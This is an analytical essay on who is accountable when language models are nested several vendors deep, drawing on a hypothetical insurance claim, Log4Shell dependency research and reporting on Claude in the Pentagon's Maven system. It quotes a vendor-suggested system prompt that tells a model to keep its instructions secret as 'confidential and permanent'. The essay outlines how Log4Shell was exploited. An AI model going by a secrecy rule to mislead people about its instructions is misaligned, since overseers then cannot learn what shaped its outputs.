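# Who makes the decision when AI models are nested inside layered vendor software

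## How a model comes to sit several vendors deep

Organisations now rely on many AI models that they never chose. A hospital buys patient-record software, or an employer buys software to sort job applications, and a language model inside the product summarises, ranks or drafts. The vendor, the company that sells the product, often did not make the model. It may rent the model from another company, which may have adapted it from somebody else's. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work and acts on the outputs. Companies closer to the model's maker are upstream, and anyone closer to the person affected by an output is downstream.

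A transitive dependency is a software component that a product relies on only because another of its components does. The standard example is Log4j, a logging component that was in a great many products when a serious flaw in it came to light in 2021. A model several vendors deep is also a transitive dependency, but its behaviour depends on instructions, documents and settings that several companies add, and each company can change its own part at any time. It is therefore unclear whether a deployer can find out which model and version produced a given output, and under whose instructions. If the deployer cannot, it is also unclear who made the decision that followed.

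### One claim and five companies

A hypothetical insurer buys a claims platform, a web application that its staff use to handle claims from first notice to payment. The platform vendor did not want to build its own tool for summarizing medical files, so it pays a smaller company, the summary vendor, to provide one. The summary vendor trains no models. It sends requests to a cloud company's endpoint, a network address that takes in a request and returns a model's answer. The model behind this endpoint is a fine-tune, which the cloud company made by further training a base model on medical and insurance documents. The base model is a general model that the cloud company licenses from a model developer. Five companies are now involved, and the insurer has a contract only with the platform vendor.

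A postal worker tears the cartilage in her knee and claims on her accident policy. On page 41 of her 60-page file, her family doctor mentions that the same knee hurt for a few weeks in 2019 and then recovered. An adjuster at the insurer uploads the file to the platform, which looks up her policy and attaches the clauses that seem relevant, including an exclusion for pre-existing conditions. The platform also attaches a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company adds to a model's input and that users normally do not see. This one limits the response to 200 words and requires a flag on anything relevant to coverage.

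The package goes to the summary vendor, which adds its own system prompt about medical terms. The vendor's router, software that picks a model for each request, sends short files to a cheap model and long files, such as this 60-page one, to a bigger model. The cloud company's machines run the fine-tune and return text, and the summary vendor's filter removes the names of third parties. A few seconds after the upload, the adjuster sees a box with the platform's logo, the heading "Claim summary", and the words "pre-existing knee condition (2019)". He applies the exclusion, and the insurer refuses the claim.

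| Company | What it adds | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer (the deployer) | The claimant's file | The file, the finished summary, its contract with the platform vendor |
| Platform vendor | A system prompt; clauses it retrieves from the policy | Its own prompt and clauses, the file, the summary that comes back |
| Summary vendor | A second system prompt, the router, the filter | Its own three parts, the platform's package as it arrives, the name of the endpoint |
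| Cloud company | The fine-tune and the serving settings | The base model's version, its own training data, the full text of each request |
| Model developer | The weights of the base model (the numbers learned in training) | Its own training and tests, and perhaps monthly usage totals |

The cloud company holds more of the raw material than anyone else, because every prompt and document ends up on its machines. But the text arrives as one block, with no reliable record of which company wrote which sentence, and the cloud company doesn't know that a refusal letter depends on the answer. Its contract may also forbid it to keep the text.

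The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Of the uses they reported, 64% were back-office tools, such as those that extract data from invoices, audio recordings or medical reports. The insurers relied heavily on third parties, buying finished products or building on models that others had trained. According to *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*, a digest of the results by the law firm DLA Piper, insurers tend to buy standard tools for general needs and develop their own applications where they want a competitive edge. Those applications are still built on existing third-party or open-source models, so developing in-house shortens the chain of vendors but doesn't eliminate it.

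### The configuration, and why it changes

Asking which model wrote the summary for the knee claim is too narrow, because a model's name covers only one or two of the things that shaped that output. A full answer would give all of them, together called the configuration: the base weights, the fine-tune, both system prompts, the retrieved clauses, the router's choice, the filter and the serving settings (such as the maximum answer length and how much randomness goes into choosing words).

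The other items matter, and so does the layer they sit in. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models which of 50 demographic groups the user belonged to, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. In one experiment, each model described all 50 groups to users from each group, and the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions each group received across these users. In five of the six models, that gap was wider on average when the user's identity was in the system prompt. For GPT-4o-mini, the placement made practically no difference.

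In another experiment, the models ranked four cases for a scarce resource across 40 scenarios. The rankings also changed depending on where information about the user appeared. In an organ-transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user gave the same information. These models are from 2024, and the size of the effect may well differ in current ones, but companies along the chain can still add instructions without seeing what the others have added. Neumann and colleagues faced the same limit. They could vary the prompts that a customer writes but had no access to the developers' underlying prompts.

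Asking the model for its instructions does not solve this problem. Neumann and colleagues cite a system prompt, suggested to customers by Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, that tells the model to decline such requests because its rules are "confidential and permanent". If a model has been given a prompt like this, its answer is poor evidence of what its instructions are.

A configuration also changes often. The model developer releases new weights, the cloud company retrains its fine-tune, the summary vendor rewrites a line of its prompt after another customer complains, and the platform vendor updates its store of policy wordings. Each company probably regards its own change as routine maintenance. None of them needs to rename anything, so the insurer's screen looks the same. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, connect these changes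 to the way companies now develop software in short cycles, revise it constantly after release, and sell it under service agreements that let them change or withdraw it at will.

A rough sum gives a feel for how quickly this adds up. Leave out the serving settings and count six parts: base weights, fine-tune, prompts, document store, router rules and filter. Suppose that each changes at random, independently of the others, once every 60 days on average. (The 60 days is made up for illustration.) Over 30 days a given part then has a chance of e^−0.5, about 61%, of staying as it was. The chance that all six stay as they were is

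(e^−0.5)^6 = e^−3 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. The assumptions can bend quite far before the insurer is comfortable. If each part changed only once a year on average, there would still be a 39% chance that something had moved within the month. If the companies made all their changes on the same day, the chance of an untouched month would climb back to 61%, which is as good as it gets at that pace. Most changes would make no difference to a knee claim. But the insurer cannot tell which ones do, and whatever testing it did before signing the contract was a test of a configuration that has very likely gone.

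### Three meanings of "making the decision"

Suppose the cloud company replaced its fine-tuned model with a new version in the first week of March and kept the same endpoint. The postal worker's summary would have read "knee pain in 2019, resolved" with the February version, but with the March version it read "pre-existing knee condition". That makes it hard to say who decided to refuse her claim.

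That depends on what "decided" means. It can mean *what caused the output*, and then the answer is the cloud company's new fine-tune, since nothing else differed between February and March. (Causes do depend on the comparison. Set against a careful person reading all 60 pages, the cause is the insurer's choice to work from summaries in the first place.)

Asking who made the decision can mean asking who could have changed the output. In that sense, the best candidate is the summary vendor. It could have tested the March version on old files, stayed with the February version for as long as the cloud company offered it, or instructed the model to quote doctors word for word. The cloud company could also have withdrawn its fine-tune, but nobody had told it that anything was wrong.

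Or it can mean *who must answer for the decision*. To the postal worker that is the insurer, which took her premiums and signed the letter. (What the law demands of the companies behind a deployer is a further matter, which the American case *Mobley v. Workday* has begun to test.)

The adjuster could have turned to page 41, and the insurer was always free to ignore the summary. But the insurer could not change the summary and had no sign that it had become less reliable since February. It had also bought the product so that adjusters would not have to read 60 pages. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, accept that a human who acts on an AI's recommendation makes the final decision "in theory at least", but they see a clear risk that such people end up rubber-stamping the recommendations. They would still hold the firm responsible for training its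 staff not to do so.

Much regulation is based on the assumption that the three meanings refer to one party. Reed and colleagues write that regulators assume a firm knows the risks of its own activity and can control them, which is why it seems fair to hold the firm responsible for them. In a chain of vendors, other firms have some of that knowledge and control. Reed and colleagues list three ways a risk can stay hidden from the firm at the end of the chain, and the knee claim can illustrate each. First, the cloud company may have known from its tests that the March fine-tune was too quick to label old complaints as conditions, and kept the results confidential. Second, the company may not have known this itself. Third, the fine-tune may not have been faulty on its own, because the loose label would be harmless in a hospital archive and led to a refusal only when combined with the exclusion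 clause that the platform had retrieved.

That last possibility is awkward because a company can check its own part thoroughly and correctly find nothing wrong. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible and have regulators extend some responsibility to upstream companies, in proportion to what each knew, controlled and could have prevented. That seems sensible, but it assumes someone can reconstruct what each company contributed.

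### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point along a supply chain beyond which a given actor cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and it may know whom those companies deal with in turn. Beyond that, it may have no way of knowing who is involved or where the data goes.

The insurer knows its platform vendor, and it knows the summary vendor one step further down if the contract or some privacy paperwork lists that company as a subcontractor. It doesn't know about the cloud company, the cloud company's fine-tune or the base model. The model developer, in turn, has never heard of the claims platform. Even when the insurer knows the summary vendor's name, it may know nothing about that vendor's prompt.

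Cobbe and colleagues add that the chain can differ from one request to the next. In their example, software that detects a face in a video may pass the image to a separate recognition service, which has its own suppliers, while a video with no face never takes that path. The summary vendor's router likewise sends long and short files down different paths. A list of suppliers drawn up when the insurer signs its contract therefore describes the paths a claim might take. It may become clear which path a claim took only after the output exists, and then only to someone who kept a record.

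Assessing a system's risks properly requires understanding both how its makers produced it and where its users apply it, and in many chains no single company understands both. Cobbe and colleagues call effective risk management under these conditions "difficult if not impossible". Some measures would help companies see further along the chain, such as tracking data as it flows between companies or requiring providers to ask customers how they intend to use a service. Cobbe and colleagues do not expect any of these to overcome the problem easily.

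Their argument is based on how companies build and sell such services; they did not measure how far any particular firm could see. The limited survey evidence is consistent with it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of firms in a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority were already using AI. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, summarising the results from 118 firms, reported that third parties had implemented a third of all use cases, up from 17% in 2022, and that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. These figures are from late 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) listed the next survey as due in 2026.

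### The chain as a graph

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models a supply chain as a directed graph, in which each point is a component, such as a dataset or a model, and an arrow runs from one component to another if the first was used to make the second. A component's parents are those with arrows directly into it, and its ancestors are those further back. A company usually knows its component's parents and sometimes the grandparents. If it can see *m* steps back, anything that happens between ancestors more than *m* steps away is a "hidden interaction".

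Suppose the cloud company fine-tuned the model on a commercial claims manual, and the platform retrieves passages from the same manual. The model's summary and the retrieved passage will then tend to agree. To the insurer's adjuster, they look like two sources confirming each other, but both draw on the same manual.

Two other properties of these graphs limit what a deployer can find out or fix. First, AI components blend together, and Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup. Different combinations of ancestors can produce a component that behaves identically, so in general nobody can work out a finished product's ingredients from its behaviour. Second, control is dispersed, so an upstream company can make a change that no downstream adjustment can undo. The downstream company's only remedy is then to switch suppliers.

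The same researchers asked what happens when a deployer has to explain a decision. The explanations they studied are local ones: simple estimates of how much the output would move if each input changed slightly. A company with access to the whole system can compute such an estimate directly. A company at the end of a chain has to combine an explanation of its own component with whatever explanations its suppliers pass down, and each of those contains some error. For a straight chain of *d* components, and under some simplifying assumptions about the errors, Hopkins and colleagues proved that

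final error ≤ C₃^(d−1) × (error at the top) + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2)),

where "error" is the average squared distance between the estimated explanation and the true one, and C₃ and C₄ are constants that depend on the size of the components and the noise in each estimate. They also showed that the bound is tight. When C₃ is greater than 1, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. At C₃ = 2, for instance, a chain of five could multiply the error at the top by 16, before the second term adds anything.

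They then built chains of small neural networks and compared the two kinds of explanation. The longer the chain and the more suppliers at each level, the less the explanations resembled each other. A person trying to turn a rejection into an acceptance also had to make larger changes when following the chain's explanation than when following the direct one. These were toy networks trained on synthetic numbers, very different from a language model summarizing a medical file, so the insurer can't get a usable figure from the formula. But the insurer still faces the difficulty it describes. If the postal worker asks why, the insurer can pass on only what the platform vendor tells it, which rests on what the summary vendor told the platform vendor.

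### Mapping the chain from public documents

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far by outsiders to draw the whole graph. Its points are organisations, where Hopkins and colleagues had components, and its links cover investment, partnership and regulation as well as supply. The researchers started from 36 model providers and searched Google for news of each provider's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022. A language model then went through every page twice and extracted each relationship between two organisations. By the end of October 2026 this had yielded more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. Stricter filtering, which among other things drops organisations that appear only once or twice, leaves 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand against the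 original pages and found 45 right in every respect and one with the wrong status. The source pages for the other four were no longer available.

Some of the entries closely resemble the insurer's situation. In one, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud. In another, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, which puts those clients two steps from OpenAI.

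But the map includes only published information. Cen and colleagues left out paid databases so that anyone could check the sources, and they state that confidential deals are missing and famous firms are over-represented. About 80% of the links, counted month by month, rest on a single document. Coverage is densest around the big model providers because the search began there.

So the insurer's chain would probably show up only in part. A model developer and a cloud company have good reason to announce a licensing deal. The summary vendor has a reason not to name the cloud company, because a platform vendor that knew the supplier might buy from it directly. Any link that appeared would show only that one company supplies models to another, not the version, the prompts or the date of the last change.

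The map might let the insurer make a decent guess about which developer supplied the model. Among the 1,204 companies with links related to AI models, the best-connected tenth account for about 85% of the relationships, though the choice of starting points may inflate that figure somewhat. A deployer that knows nothing about its chain could therefore name a handful of developers and have a fair chance of including the right one. The insurer would still not know which of that developer's models had processed the knee claim, or what the companies in between had done to it.

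## Log4Shell: how long organisations took to find a buried component

In December 2021, organisations all over the world had to find out whether one named piece of software, Log4j, was running anywhere on their systems, and in which version. This was simpler than the insurer's question about what had shaped a particular output, but many organisations struggled to answer it. Researchers have since measured how long the flawed versions stayed in use.

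### What Log4j does, and what went wrong

Log4j is a free component that programs written in Java use to keep a log, the running record that engineers read when something breaks. A web shop might use it to write down every failed login, along with the username the visitor typed. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation, and developers have built it into thousands of software packages.

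In July 2013 a member of the open-source community proposed a feature that let Log4j replace a specially marked name with an object fetched from elsewhere, through a standard Java lookup service called JNDI. The volunteers accepted it. But Log4j also acted on such names inside the messages it recorded, and strangers can often choose what those messages contain. An attacker could type a marked name into the web shop's login box, and Log4j would record it, follow it to a server the attacker controlled, download code from there and run it. The attacker needed no password, and nobody at the shop had to click on anything. The flaw became known as Log4Shell, and US government analysts scored its severity 10.0 out of 10.

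An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. The flaw became public on 9 December, and Apache released a repaired version the next day. Researchers then found further flaws in Log4j, and Apache released three more upgrades before the end of the month. Even an organisation that had found all its copies on 10 December had to update them three more times to stay current.

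### How a package arrives through other packages

Java developers get most of their components from a public repository called Maven Central. A project lists the packages it needs, and the build tool, Maven, downloads them, the packages they depend on, and so on down the chain. Suppose the insurer's platform vendor wants to export reports as PDFs. Its developers add one PDF package, which needs a font package, which needs a file-reading package, which uses Log4j. Log4j is now part of the claims platform, though nobody at the vendor chose to include it, and the insurer receives the platform as one finished product.

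Most of the affected packages got Log4j indirectly, through other packages. Google (2021) counted 35,863 packages on Maven Central, more than 8% of the repository, with at least one version that depended on the affected code as of 16 December 2021. Only about 7,000 of them depended on it directly. In over 80% of the packages the flaw was more than one level down, in most cases five levels down and in some cases nine.

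Google's first count of affected packages was about twice the true figure because it included two parts of Log4j. The official notice of the flaw had listed both, but a later version listed only log4j-core. The corrected count, as of 19 December, was a little over 17,000 packages, or roughly 4% of the repository. The depth figures come from the earlier count. Google could search an index of the whole repository, but an ordinary company had no such index of its own software.

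Log4j was unusually widespread, but software commonly inherits flaws from its dependencies. Ul Haq, Wang and Allison (2025), in *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central*, examined about four million releases and found that 1% had a known flaw of their own, while 46.8% had inherited at least one. *Decoding Dependency Risks* (2025), which covers only the latest release of each package, found that 60.20% had inherited a flaw within two levels of dependencies and 62.89% within three.

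### The review board's account of the search

The fullest account of the search is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The board was created at President Biden's direction to study major cyber incidents, and Log4j was its first case. Over 90 days it gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals through interviews and written requests. Everyone took part voluntarily, and most of the evidence was American. The board acknowledged that it had not reached every sector and that experiences might have differed in some it missed, such as medical devices.

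Its central finding was that no "customer list" existed for Log4j. Apache gives the software away and, like most open-source projects, does not know who uses it, so nobody could warn the affected organisations directly. Each one had to search its own systems and wait for its vendors to search theirs. The few organisations that already knew where they used Log4j coped best. Some companies kept bills of materials, machine-readable lists of a product's components, but none of the users' groups the panel spoke to reported having found Log4j with one.

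One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response, about what sixteen people work in a year. That figure covers repairs as well as searching. The Board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer".

All this is testimony, and we can't use it to calculate a typical number of days that an organisation needed to find its copies. Organisations searched inside private networks. Outside researchers can measure how long published software kept using the flawed versions, which is related but different.

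### How long the repair took to spread

Attentive developers fixed the flaw quickly. Maeprasart, Ouni and Kula (2024), in *Drop it All or Pick it Up?*, studied 53 affected open-source projects and found that developers typically added a fix about six days after the flaw became public. But they collected data only up to 27 December 2021, so the figure leaves out slower projects that added a fix after that date.

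Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats*, followed packages for much longer. Among 10,650 packages that depended directly on log4j-core, they found 2,210 updates from an older version to 2.17.0 or later. About 73% of these came within three months and 95% within a year. These percentages cover only the packages that updated, not all affected packages. The other four-fifths of the 10,650 presumably include some that never used an old version, some that their developers had abandoned, and some that simply never upgraded.

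The figures are worse when they include indirect dependents. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem*, tracked the share of affected libraries whose latest version still contained the flaw. That share fell to 65% in the first three months, then declined more and more slowly, reaching half after 308 days. Direct dependents recovered fastest. Fifteen months after the disclosure, developers were still publishing new versions with the flaw, and 94% of these had inherited it indirectly. The researchers also checked 9,220 reasonably popular Java projects on GitHub. Of the 973 that used log4j-core, 392 still had a vulnerable version.

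The way Java developers specify versions explains much of this. According to Zhang and colleagues, more than 99% of the dependency requirements on Maven Central name a single preferred version, so a repaired Log4j doesn't pass down the chain automatically. The file reader's maintainers have to specify the new version and publish a release, then the font package's maintainers have to do the same, and so on down to the claims platform. Google contrasted this with npm, the equivalent repository for JavaScript, where developers often accept any version within a range. Their software can then pick up a fix, or a new fault, the next time they build it.

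*Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of depth across 2,676 known flaws and more than 132,000 projects. In the figures below, level 0 is the flawed package itself, level 1 is a package that uses it directly, and so on.

| Level | Days from the flaw's publication to a clean release, median | The same, mean | Days from the last flawed release to the clean one, median |
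|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 215 | 62 |
| 1 | 140 | 429 | 40 |
| 3 | 355 | 792 | 41 |
| 5 | 676 | 1,145 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,822 | 2,075 | 41 |

Each extra level adds roughly six months of delay. But the last column hardly changes from level 1 onwards, so projects deep in the chain did not take longer to put out their next release. A typical project at level 5 carried the flaw for nearly two years, then removed it in an ordinary update 39 days after the previous one. Przymus and colleagues conclude that delays accumulate along the chain, with no single level especially slow. Deep chains may also contain more neglected packages, which would partly explain the pattern.

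### Vulnerable downloads four years later

Sonatype runs Maven Central, so it can see which versions of Log4j people download. It also sells tools for managing such components, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem looking serious, but its data show steady improvement. In early 2022, close to half of Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. Cloud Wars put the share at one in four a year after the disclosure. In 2025 it was about 13% of nearly 300 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025). The share varied widely by country, from 29% in India and 28% in China to 9% in the United States and 8% in France. ITPro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI*, drawing on Sonatype's next report, puts the number of vulnerable downloads in 2025 at 42 million.

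An automated system may download the same file every time it rebuilds a program, so 42 million downloads could come from a far smaller number of programs. Figures for applications in use are lower. In December 2023 the security company Veracode reported on more than 38,000 applications at nearly 3,900 organisations, and ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* gives the share running versions open to Log4Shell itself as 2.8%.

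*A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and V., 2026) examines attack traffic recorded by a monitoring system in India between December 2021 and October 2025. Attempts continued throughout, though they came increasingly from a smaller set of recurring machines.

### What security chiefs believe they can see

A more recent survey suggests that organisations still can't see far into their supply chains. In a press release, Panorays (2026) reported that 15% of 200 security chiefs at US companies said they had full visibility into their software supply chains, up from 3% a year earlier. Only 41% monitored risk beyond their direct suppliers, and only 22% had a formal process for vetting AI tools.

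Panorays, which sells software for monitoring suppliers, paid the research firm Global Surveyz to run the survey in October 2025. The respondents rated themselves, and the rise amounts to about 30 people in one sample against 6 in the other. The press release reports both the rise and a decline in overall visibility. The rise therefore deserves less weight than the low level.

A longer account on the Panorays website describes the 15% as having visibility of their suppliers, their suppliers' suppliers and companies further back. A security chief could know every one of those companies by name without knowing that a product from one of them contains Log4j, or a language model.

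### Buried flaws that did no harm

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers had generally exploited Log4Shell less than many experts had predicted. When the Board finished its work in mid-2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. Still, five days after the disclosure the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw, and one security firm later investigated several ransomware cases that had started with it.

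The low level of reported exploitation is weaker evidence than it looks, as the Board itself explained. Nobody kept a central record of break-ins, many organisations never checked how an intruder had got in, and reporting was mostly voluntary. The huge effort to patch systems that December may also have prevented a good deal of harm. In any case, low exploitation is evidence about how much harm came from organisations not knowing where their copies were, and doesn't show that they knew.

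A stronger objection to the large percentages for inherited flaws is that a program can include a flawed package without ever running the flawed part. Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, tested this on about three million package releases. For each release, they built a call graph, a map of which function can call which, covering the package and all its dependencies, and looked for a path from the package's own code to the flawed function. About 40% of the releases had a known flaw somewhere in their dependencies, but fewer than 1% had such a path. One flaw in a networking package was present in 142,177 releases, but only 90 had a path to it.

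So most of the exposure that Ul Haq, Przymus and their colleagues counted is probably harmless, but Log4Shell is likely to be an exception. Many versions of Log4j had the faulty feature switched on by default, and the feature acted on ordinary log messages, so a program that used a vulnerable version to record text from strangers would often have reached it. An organisation also has to find a component before it can dismiss a flaw in it as unreachable. Mir and colleagues needed a complete list of each release's dependencies before they could draw any call graph.

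### From packages to models

A quick argument from Log4j to AI models is that if organisations couldn't find a file on their own computers, they have no hope of finding a model on somebody else's.

1. Models reach organisations inside other companies' products, as Log4j did.
2. Organisations were slow to deal with Log4j because they could not see what their products contained.
3. A model inside a vendor's product is harder to trace than a package.
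4. So an organisation that has to find a particular model will take at least as long.

The Bank of England's survey and the map by Cen and colleagues support the claim about how models reach organisations. Chains of AI companies are probably shorter than the five levels typical of Log4j, though nobody has good figures.

The claim about slowness is only partly right. The best measurements, such as the 308 days, are of repair time, much of which was spent waiting for other people's releases. When a model is behind an endpoint, the cloud company can replace its fine-tune once, and every customer gets the new version with the next request. This is an extreme form of npm's version ranges. A correction to the March fine-tune could reach every insurer in an afternoon, as quickly as the fault did. The long delays in Maven should therefore not be assumed to apply to models. However, the testimony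 that most organisations did not know where Log4j was when they needed to does apply.

Whether a model is harder to trace than a package depends on what the searcher wants to know, and the differences pull both ways.

The difference people mention most is that a remote model leaves no file to scan, though this doesn't separate the two cases completely. In an interview with VentureBeat about the US government's order to remove Anthropic's models, Merritt Baer, security chief at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, pointed out that products call such models when needed and don't keep them installed. Log4j did leave files, but they were hard to find. In its *Log4j Vulnerability Alert*, the software company JFrog explains that lists of dependencies missed some copies, so it built tools to examine the program files themselves. A deployer can't examine a model on another company's servers this way.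 However, Log4j also ran on vendors' servers, and there customers had to take the vendor's word. The insurer uses its claims platform over the web, so it could not have scanned the platform for Log4j either. And a vendor that downloads a model's weights and runs them itself has a file to scan.

The strongest reason to think models are harder to trace than Log4j is that they can be changed remotely. A copy of Log4j 2.14 stays at 2.14 until somebody replaces it, so a search in February can still reveal what was running in December. But a search of the insurer's chain in April reveals only the model running then, and if nobody recorded which fine-tune was in use in March, the evidence may no longer exist.

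Models also lack a shared identifier. Every release on Maven Central has a unique name made up of its group, package and version, and Log4Shell had a catalogue number, CVE-2021-44228. A warning that used these names meant the same thing to everyone, and software could match it against a list of components, though the results could still be wrong, as Google's first count was. The developer of the base model has a name for its weights, the cloud company has another for the fine-tune, and the insurer's staff see only "Claim summary". They would not recognise a warning about the fine-tune unless somebody translated the name at each step.

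In other ways, models are easier to trace than software packages. Maven Central held 658,078 packages in the snapshot that Ul Haq and colleagues used, whereas only a handful of developers make most commercial models. A deployer can ask those developers, although their answers would not identify the fine-tune.

Calls to a remote model also cross a network, where a company can log them. In VentureBeat, Baer advises recording which services call a model, at which endpoint and with what kind of data. This works for the company whose systems make the call. The insurer's logs would show only traffic to the platform vendor. The summary vendor's logs would show the calls to the cloud company, and the insurer would have to ask for those logs.

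Billing may help most, because it creates a customer list, which Log4j never had, although each company holds only its own part. The cloud company charges the summary vendor, which charges the platform vendor, which charges the insurer. If the model developer discovered a serious fault in its weights, a warning could reach the insurer in four messages, each from a supplier to its customer, as long as every company in between passed it on. Nobody could have done that for Log4j in 2021. This doesn't work for weights that a developer gives away, since the developer then knows no more about its users than Apache did. Invoices also show how much a customer used in a month, but not which version processed the postal worker's file.

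The conclusion therefore doesn't hold as stated. An insurer with cooperative suppliers should be able to find out whose model it depends on faster than most organisations found Log4j. But unless one of the companies kept a record at the time, finding out which version of the model produced a summary in March could take longer than any search for Log4j, or be impossible.

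## Claude inside the Pentagon's Maven system

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. At the time Claude was running inside the Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir supplies to the US military for sorting and analysing intelligence. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day, and on the first morning a missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab.

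Within two days, the Pentagon had both of the insurer's problems on a much larger scale. People wanted to know what part, if any, a model had played in one terrible decision, and the Pentagon had to find everything its suppliers had built that model into.

### What each company supplies and can see

Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider...* that Claude reached the military's classified networks through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services. It was the first of the leading commercial models to run there. Anthropic trains the model, Amazon provides the cloud, Palantir builds Maven around the model, and military staff use Maven.

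The fullest public account of Anthropic's position in this chain comes from its lawsuit against the ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that the government did not dispute. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. After delivering a model, Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The model also doesn't change by itself. Each new version is a newly trained model that replaces the old one, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon test it before anyone uses it in operations.

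Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon wanted both limits removed. The limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly what the Pentagon did with the model. Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Much less is public about the layer above. Palantir and the military control any instructions that Maven adds to a request, the reports it attaches and the steps it works through, and Anthropic sees none of them. Users also make some of the choices. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has said that people who build AI applications pick the models they use, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*.

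In some ways the Pentagon was better placed than the insurer, because it knew who had developed the model. In early March Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, so any language model summarising reports there was almost certainly a version of Claude. Anthropic also could not swap the model overnight, as the cloud company did to the insurer. An investigator would still need to know which version was running on a given day and what Maven software had been built around it.

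The name "Claude" also covers models that behave differently. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, although a Claude Gov model would have suited its work better. Anthropic had to go through both the government and partner companies to fix the problem.

Cobbe and colleagues listed asking how customers use a product as a partial remedy, but one episode in the court's order suggests that an upstream company can be penalized for asking. An Anthropic executive seems to have done something like this in a remark to a vendor of operational support software about Claude's use in a military operation. The record doesn't show what the executive's concern was. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use. Emil Michael,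 the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, still cited the remark in his memo justifying the ban.

### The war in Iran and the school in Minab

Sources familiar with the military's use of AI told CBS News that the military was using Claude in the war. One of them said its main task was to go through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarising them and finding patterns and relevant information faster than an analyst could. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

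Sankar denies that AI picks the targets. In the interview that Stan describes, Sankar called targeting a process and said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, while one person can now do it in four hours. Taken literally, that leaves about 14 seconds per strike. These are an executive's round numbers, and other people may well check the plan afterwards. But a planner working anywhere near that pace has to rely on what the software shows, much as the adjuster relied on his summary.

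The missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school at about 10:45 in the morning on 28 February. The Intercept (2026) reported at least 175 dead, most of them children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers. Two US officials told The Intercept that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the attack, which President Trump had blamed on Iran. One of the officials called the strike a "targeting error" in which the military mistook the school for part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door.

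Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, used outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency to draw up the coordinates, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. CNN also reported that the military had ignored intelligence warnings before the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

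None of this shows that Claude played a part in the strike. When reporters asked whether AI had played a role, Central Command declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. It had still not released them by 26 November.

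Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). But Newsweek describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings.

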